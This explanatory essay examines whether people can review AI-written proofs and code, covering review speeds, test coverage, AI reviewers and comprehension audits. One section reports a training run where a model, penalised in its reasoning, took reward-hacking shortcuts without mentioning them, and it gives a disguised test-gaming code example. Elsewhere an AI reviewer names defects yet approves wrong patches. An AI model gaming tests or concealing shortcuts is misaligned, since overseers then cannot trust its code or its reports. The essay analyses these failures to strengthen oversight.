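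Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the legibility tax by using two models. They train a solver only to get answers right, and a translator to turn each of the solver's solutions into a form that a small verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, but training penalises it for making a wrong answer convincing.

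The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, and 56.9% were right after translation. A single model trained in a version of the original game got 22.3%, but Kim and Lee point out that it had no room to reason before writing its solution, which might explain part of its poor score. The translations also became shorter and more structured. However, the models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

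The translator's output is a kind of readable view. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the original, which is a weak requirement. This may be enough in mathematics, where an argument's validity doesn't depend on who found it. A translator for code would also need an exact check that the original and translated programs match, such as a comparison of their syntax trees.

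### Penalties that teach a model to hide

Training against visible faults can also backfire. Models in training sometimes earn rewards by taking shortcuts, such as writing code that recognises the tests, instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

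Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

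This was one small training run, separate from any released model, and it didn't measure how readable the model's code was. How far the lesson applies elsewhere depends on what checks the text. A model's account of its reasoning can leave things out without affecting the result, but a Lean proof fails if it omits a step that the kernel needs. Penalising clumsy proofs might move the clumsiness to a place that isn't measured, such as inside a call to automation, but it couldn't make a false theorem pass.

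Code is more exposed, because tests cover only some inputs. Suppose that a function should add 10% tax to a list of prices, and that a model knows the only test uses three prices of 20, for which the answer is 66. Either of these would pass:

```
Obvious                            Disguised

def total(prices):                 CACHE = {1200: 66}
    if prices == [20, 20, 20]:
        return 66                  def total(prices):
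    return sum(prices)                 key = sum(p * p for p in prices)

return CACHE.get(key, sum(prices))
```

Both versions add tax to the order in the test but to no other ordinary order. A reviewer would see the trick at once in the version on the left, but on the right it looks like a common way to save time, in which a program stores answers it has already worked out. If training penalised only the tricks that a grader could recognise, it would favour the version on the right.

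Comments and summaries resemble the reasoning even more closely, since no compiler or kernel checks them. A model rewarded for reassuring comments could learn to leave out the awkward facts that a reviewer most needs. Nobody has shown this for comments, but the risk is a good reason to base rewards on checks of the code itself. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) audits the program that a model submits instead of the model's reasoning, citing earlier evidence that models learn to hide exploits. The audit can overrule the program verifier.

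### People who rewrite AI proofs

People can also rewrite AI output, and in 2026 they did so quickly for some famous results. The Jacobian conjecture was about maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. For this map the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the map can be undone by another polynomial map, which sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*). The conjecture was that a polynomial map can undo any polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

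By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check the counterexample, a reader computes the determinant and confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. The check does not explain why such a map exists, and a "digestion" is an attempt to understand why.

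In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The task in 3-SAT is to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. The conditions for colouring Pythagorean triples, such as `x3 or x4 or x5`, have this form. The refutation came with a Lean proof, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

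Knowing that the result was true probably helped them, but the Lean proof doesn't show that the simpler proofs are correct. Each is a new argument, and readers have to check it themselves until somebody formalises it. The hypothesis would still be false if one of these proofs contained a mistake, but readers could get the wrong idea of why it failed.

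## How much code reviewers can read, and the case for not reading it

Mathematicians have rewritten AI proofs of a few famous results so that people can follow them. Nobody could do this for most AI output, and people may not even be able to read it all. Better notation lets reviewers read faster, so it helps to know how fast they read now and how much faster they would need to be to keep up.

### How fast people can review code

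A widely quoted study of code review took place at Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product over ten months ending in 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the 2,500 reviews, which covered 3.2 million lines. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a change was longer than 200 lines. The study concluded that reviewers should read no more than 400 lines at once, go no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and continue for not much more than an hour. In a further result quoted by the programmer Mike Conley, 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects than average for the amount of code.

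Smart Bear, which ran the study, sells the software that Cisco's reviewers used. But its speed limit is not unusually strict, as traditional guidelines for formal inspections recommend half that speed or less. A rate of 400 lines an hour is therefore generous to the reader. Here is how long one person would need for the 26 million lines of Lean in OpenAI's proof library:

```
26,000,000 lines ÷ 400 lines an hour    =  65,000 hours
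65,000 hours ÷ 2,000 hours a year       =  32.5 working years
```

This assumes eight hours of reviewing every working day. Someone who did four one-hour sessions a day would need 65 years. Lean's kernel makes most of that reading unnecessary, but ordinary code seldom has a comparable check. The software engineer Addy Osmani describes how the maintainers of the OCaml programming language rejected a 13,000-line AI-written change because nobody had time to review it. At 400 lines an hour, the review would have taken one person more than 32 hours.

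In the experiments on layout and names, indentation produced the largest gain in reading speed, making people about 2.8 times faster. If a change in notation sped up all reviewing by that much, OpenAI's library would still take nearly 12 working years to review. That estimate is far too optimistic, because the experiment used artificial programs and models already indent their code.

Good names and simple structure would help too, but the experiments don't show by how much. If reading speed doubled, one person would still need 16 years to read the library. To finish in one year, they would have to read 13,000 lines an hour, or between three and four every second.

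In the Cisco study, code authors wrote explanatory notes for their reviewers in about 15% of reviews, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. Either the authors had noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers had relied on the notes instead of thinking for themselves. After examining 300 of these reviews, the researchers favoured the first explanation. An AI system can easily annotate every change, but the notes will bring the same benefit only if writing them leads the system to find and fix its mistakes.

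### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use.

| | Before | After |
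|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

AI may not explain the whole increase in output. When He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, AI use accounted for a rise of about 1.5 times.

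The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Pull requests also became longer. If their average length grew by the same proportion as the median, each reviewer faced about three and a half times as many changed lines as a year earlier. A reviewer who read 2.8 times as fast would still have fallen behind. People commented on a smaller share of the changes, and about half of all pull requests were still approved without any comment.

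The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix within two weeks than to submit a new feature. He et al. treat these findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that the measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

A change gets reverted only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it instead of patching it. A customer billed 660 instead of 66 will complain, but a rounding error that overcharges each customer by a penny could last for years, especially if nobody reads the code. Security holes can also go unnoticed until someone exploits them.

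Other measures are mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them. Pull requests by agents and by people differed significantly in only one of the quarters it examined. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites much worse figures from Faros AI, which monitored 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high AI use, incidents per pull request rose by 243%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31%. Faros AI is a vendor, and other things may have changed as its customers adopted AI. Still, incidents are closer than reverts to what an auditor wants to prevent.

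### How well people find faults

Human review was already unreliable before AI wrote much code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, which develops Firefox, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the approved changes. In Kaufman and Murali's test, programmers also missed about half of the wrong AI-written assertions, even though they worked under easier conditions than a reviewer of a large change would face.

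Believing that AI wrote a piece of code may make people read it more slowly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled passages for up to 60% longer, although their eye movements suggested that they were no more thorough. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many of them the participants found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

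Reviewers can also approve readable code for the wrong reasons. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two AI-written fixes for each of four security flaws. Both fixes had passed the tests. Besides correctness, participants valued a clear account of how the fix worked. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the fixes, and some participants switched to it. The experiment measured preferences, not whether people could spot a bad fix, but it shows that reviewers respond to presentation and supposed authorship as well as to what the code does.

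Having people read all the code is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A replacement only has to improve on a process that misses many faults.

### Testing programs instead of reading them

In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), the computer scientist Nir Shavit expects programs to become "algorithmic objects" that people can test but mostly can't understand. This goes further than Huntley, who would give up readable code but still have models explain it.

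Shavit argues that models write tidy functions with sensible names only because they learned from human code. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people, but once they trained against themselves, they made moves that even grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects code to become similarly hard to explain as training rewards models for what works. People could still study a program as physicists study nature, but it would take a lot of work and might teach them little. They would rely on AI tools they trust to establish whether the program was correct, fast and safe.

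Shavit thinks programming already depends on this kind of trust. A team gives someone a task, relies on them to write and test the code, and asks for a fix if it breaks. An AI author has the advantage of always being available to analyse or change its work. People would no longer have to spend effort on comments and readability, and software could become more complex than any human could follow.

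The OpenAI chip programs that engineers reportedly couldn't explain already resemble Shavit's objects, and they can be tested by checking their answers against a plain version of the same calculation. In chess, the rules likewise determine who has won. Most software has no such ready-made standard, so somebody has to decide what the right answers are before any tool can test for them.

#### What tests can't show

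Even when the correct outputs are known, tests cover a tiny fraction of a program's possible inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years.

Testers can try a random sample instead. If a program fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* random tests is

```
(1 − p)ⁿ
```

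This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A program that passes a million random tests therefore probably fails on fewer than three inputs in a million. A payment system that handles ten million payments a day could still get nearly 30 of them wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but an attacker chooses inputs that ordinary customers never would. A program can also contain a special case for the test, like the function that stored the answer 66 and added no tax to other orders. Shavit's comparison with physical objects fails here, because weighing a stone does not change its weight.

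#### When the checker shares the author's faults

Shavit would rely on AI tools to find what simple tests miss. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of faulty programs, but those programs came from benchmarks, where the task description specifies what the code should do.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested whether Claude could find bugs when doing so takes knowledge that isn't in the code. Claude found every planted bug in five functions with textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years. In five other functions, which required knowledge of a particular field, its success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. One of these, `interpolate_rate`, used the wrong method to estimate a value between known ones. Claude reviewed it five times, and each time raised a different concern and declared the method correct.

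Such errors are hard to see, as an example from finance shows. Suppose the interest rate is 2% for one year and 4% for three years, and a program has to estimate the rate for two years. Drawing a straight line between the rates gives 3%. Another common method, which works with the logarithms of bond prices, gives about 3.5%. Both methods are sensible, and a reviewer can't tell from the code which one the bank has agreed to use.

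The experiment was tiny, and Claude proposed the design. Repeating it with four models from three families still gave detection rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and function. Using a different model can help, but a model can't supply a rule it hasn't been given.

Models may also be too lenient towards code that resembles their own. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that AI judges underestimated the correctness of human-written code compared with model-written code. The models tested are now old, but the bias would be a serious problem if it persisted, because AI judges would mostly be reviewing AI-written code.

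A second check is much less useful when both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faults will get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 10% will get past both, so the second review adds nothing.

A tool can find a fault and still approve the code. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Anthropic's model Haiku, set to high effort, accepted 28 wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. It may have treated the missing behaviour as outside the task's requirements. Someone who read only the verdicts would have missed these warnings.

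### A responsible person for every change

Osmani, who helps build an AI coding tool, used to advise people to review every line of generated code. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) now says that every change needs some review and a person responsible for the decision to release it, but this person doesn't have to read every line. For some changes, an AI reviewer may do most of the reviewing.

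Osmani expects every industry to stop reading most of its code line by line once it has another good reason to trust that code. How soon depends on how hard it is to check code that nobody has read and to undo failures that the checks miss. A company can fix a badly placed button in minutes but can't undo a leak of medical records. People could trust older code generators themselves because they gave the same output every time. Language models don't reliably do this, so Osmani thinks the trust has to come from the checks around them.

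He also points out that finding bugs is only part of what reviewers do. In a 2013 study at Microsoft, 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects. In the rest, developers taught one another, shared background knowledge or suggested better approaches. A tool that finds bugs doesn't replace all of this work.

By mid-2026, Anthropic's typical engineer was merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An AI reviewer checks nearly every change, and engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as wrong. A person still approves each change. Anthropic estimated that the AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. The company's earlier checks had missed those bugs, so this would have been an improvement, but about two thirds of them would still have got through.

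Osmani's position is the most practical for ordinary software, but it depends heavily on the person who approves the change. Someone who approves code without understanding it can take the blame for a failure but can do little to prevent it. The silent approvals that He and colleagues counted show how easily such approval can become routine.

#### Choosing what to read

Osmani leaves the approver to decide which changes need careful reading. People may not do this well without help. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), developers trusted routine AI-written code and security-critical code about equally. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, but only 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention and 13% to choose between pull requests.

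Osmani's two costs suggest a simple way to choose. A reviewer could estimate the loss that each change might cause and compare it with the time needed to read it. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| | New page design | New refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that the checks miss it | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of a missed fault | $100 | $100,000 |
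| Expected loss | $5 | $1,000 |
| Length | 400 lines | 40 lines |
| Reading time | 1 hour | 6 minutes |

The expected loss is the product of the first three rows. The page design is five times as likely as the refund rule to contain a fault, but reading the refund rule is a far better use of time.

The estimates would be rough, and a model that wrote the code might underrate its own faults when estimating. Reviewers should therefore also read some changes chosen at random. The faults they found would show whether the estimates were reliable, and every part of the code would have some chance of being inspected.

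### Reading all of the critical code

For software that controls an aircraft or a medical device, the harm from a missed fault may be impossible to undo, so by Osmani's own reasoning people should be slowest to stop reading that code. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, adds that people tend to trust automated systems too much, so they accept wrong suggestions and overlook omissions, such as a missing test. He urges reviewers of AI-written code to be even more vigilant.

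Safety rules still call for code review. NASA's rule SWE-087 requires project managers to carry out peer reviews or inspections of software requirements, code, test procedures and other items. Reviewing the test procedures is a useful precaution when the same model may have written both the code and its tests. The rule doesn't necessarily require anyone to read every line, because each project's plans define which code to review. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, also calls for reviews and analyses as well as tests. AdaCore's *A Fresh Take on DO-178C Software Reviews* lists source code among the items that developers review and quotes the standard's description of a review as "a qualitative assessment of correctness".

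People can read all of the critical code if it is short enough. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, which would take about 22 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. A reviewer doing four one-hour sessions a day would finish in just over a working week, so several people could each read the whole kernel.

Reviewing only the critical code works only if the rest of the code can't interfere with it. A suitably configured seL4 system provides much of this protection, so people could run large, unread programs on top of a small kernel that they had studied thoroughly. The unread programs might still work badly, but they could do less damage elsewhere. Limiting how much code is critical may be the best way to keep human review of critical software possible, since it can save far more reading than any improvement in notation.

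### Asking authors to explain their work

Reading every line of a program doesn't guarantee understanding it, and may not be necessary to understand its design. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing understanding directly at companies that develop advanced AI. It calls approval without comprehension "meaningless" and quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

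In their scheme, independent auditors select a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns, and question the people responsible for it. The meeting resembles a doctoral oral exam, and the people being questioned may not use AI during it. As a group, they must thoroughly understand the design and what the code does, and have a good grasp of the results. They don't have to explain everything that happens inside an AI model, since nobody can. If they fail, they must stop developing that work until they can show they understand it.

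Auditing a sample is enough to reveal a widespread problem. If people don't understand 10% of the work they approve, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of finding at least one case. If the share is only one in a thousand, the chance falls to 2%, so the audits offer little protection against a single dangerous change. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check their work more carefully if they know they may have to explain it, and cite an earlier experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions were more careful. Nobody has tested the full scheme.

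STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has adopted a milder version by requiring a video with every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important problems without understanding those problems or why they matter. The video is mainly meant to make sure that authors understand their result and can present it properly.

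STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a talk of 20 to 30 minutes that covers the main ideas and difficulties of the proof. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it and mainly judge the paper, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering its technical merits.

*The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, asks readers whether they would find a proof of P ≠ NP satisfying if Lean had verified it but they couldn't understand it. Someone who only wanted to know whether the conjecture, the most famous in computer science, was true could say yes. But the theory conference STOC also wants its speakers to be able to answer questions from people who hope to build on their work.

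A talk takes about half an hour however long the proof is, so reviewers can still use this kind of check when proofs get too long to read. If STOC received 1,600 papers, the top of the range its committee expected, watching every video once would take about 670 hours, or less than seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. But a recording is a weaker test than an oral examination, because an author could rehearse an explanation that a model wrote, and reviewers can't interrupt a video to ask what happens without one of the assumptions.
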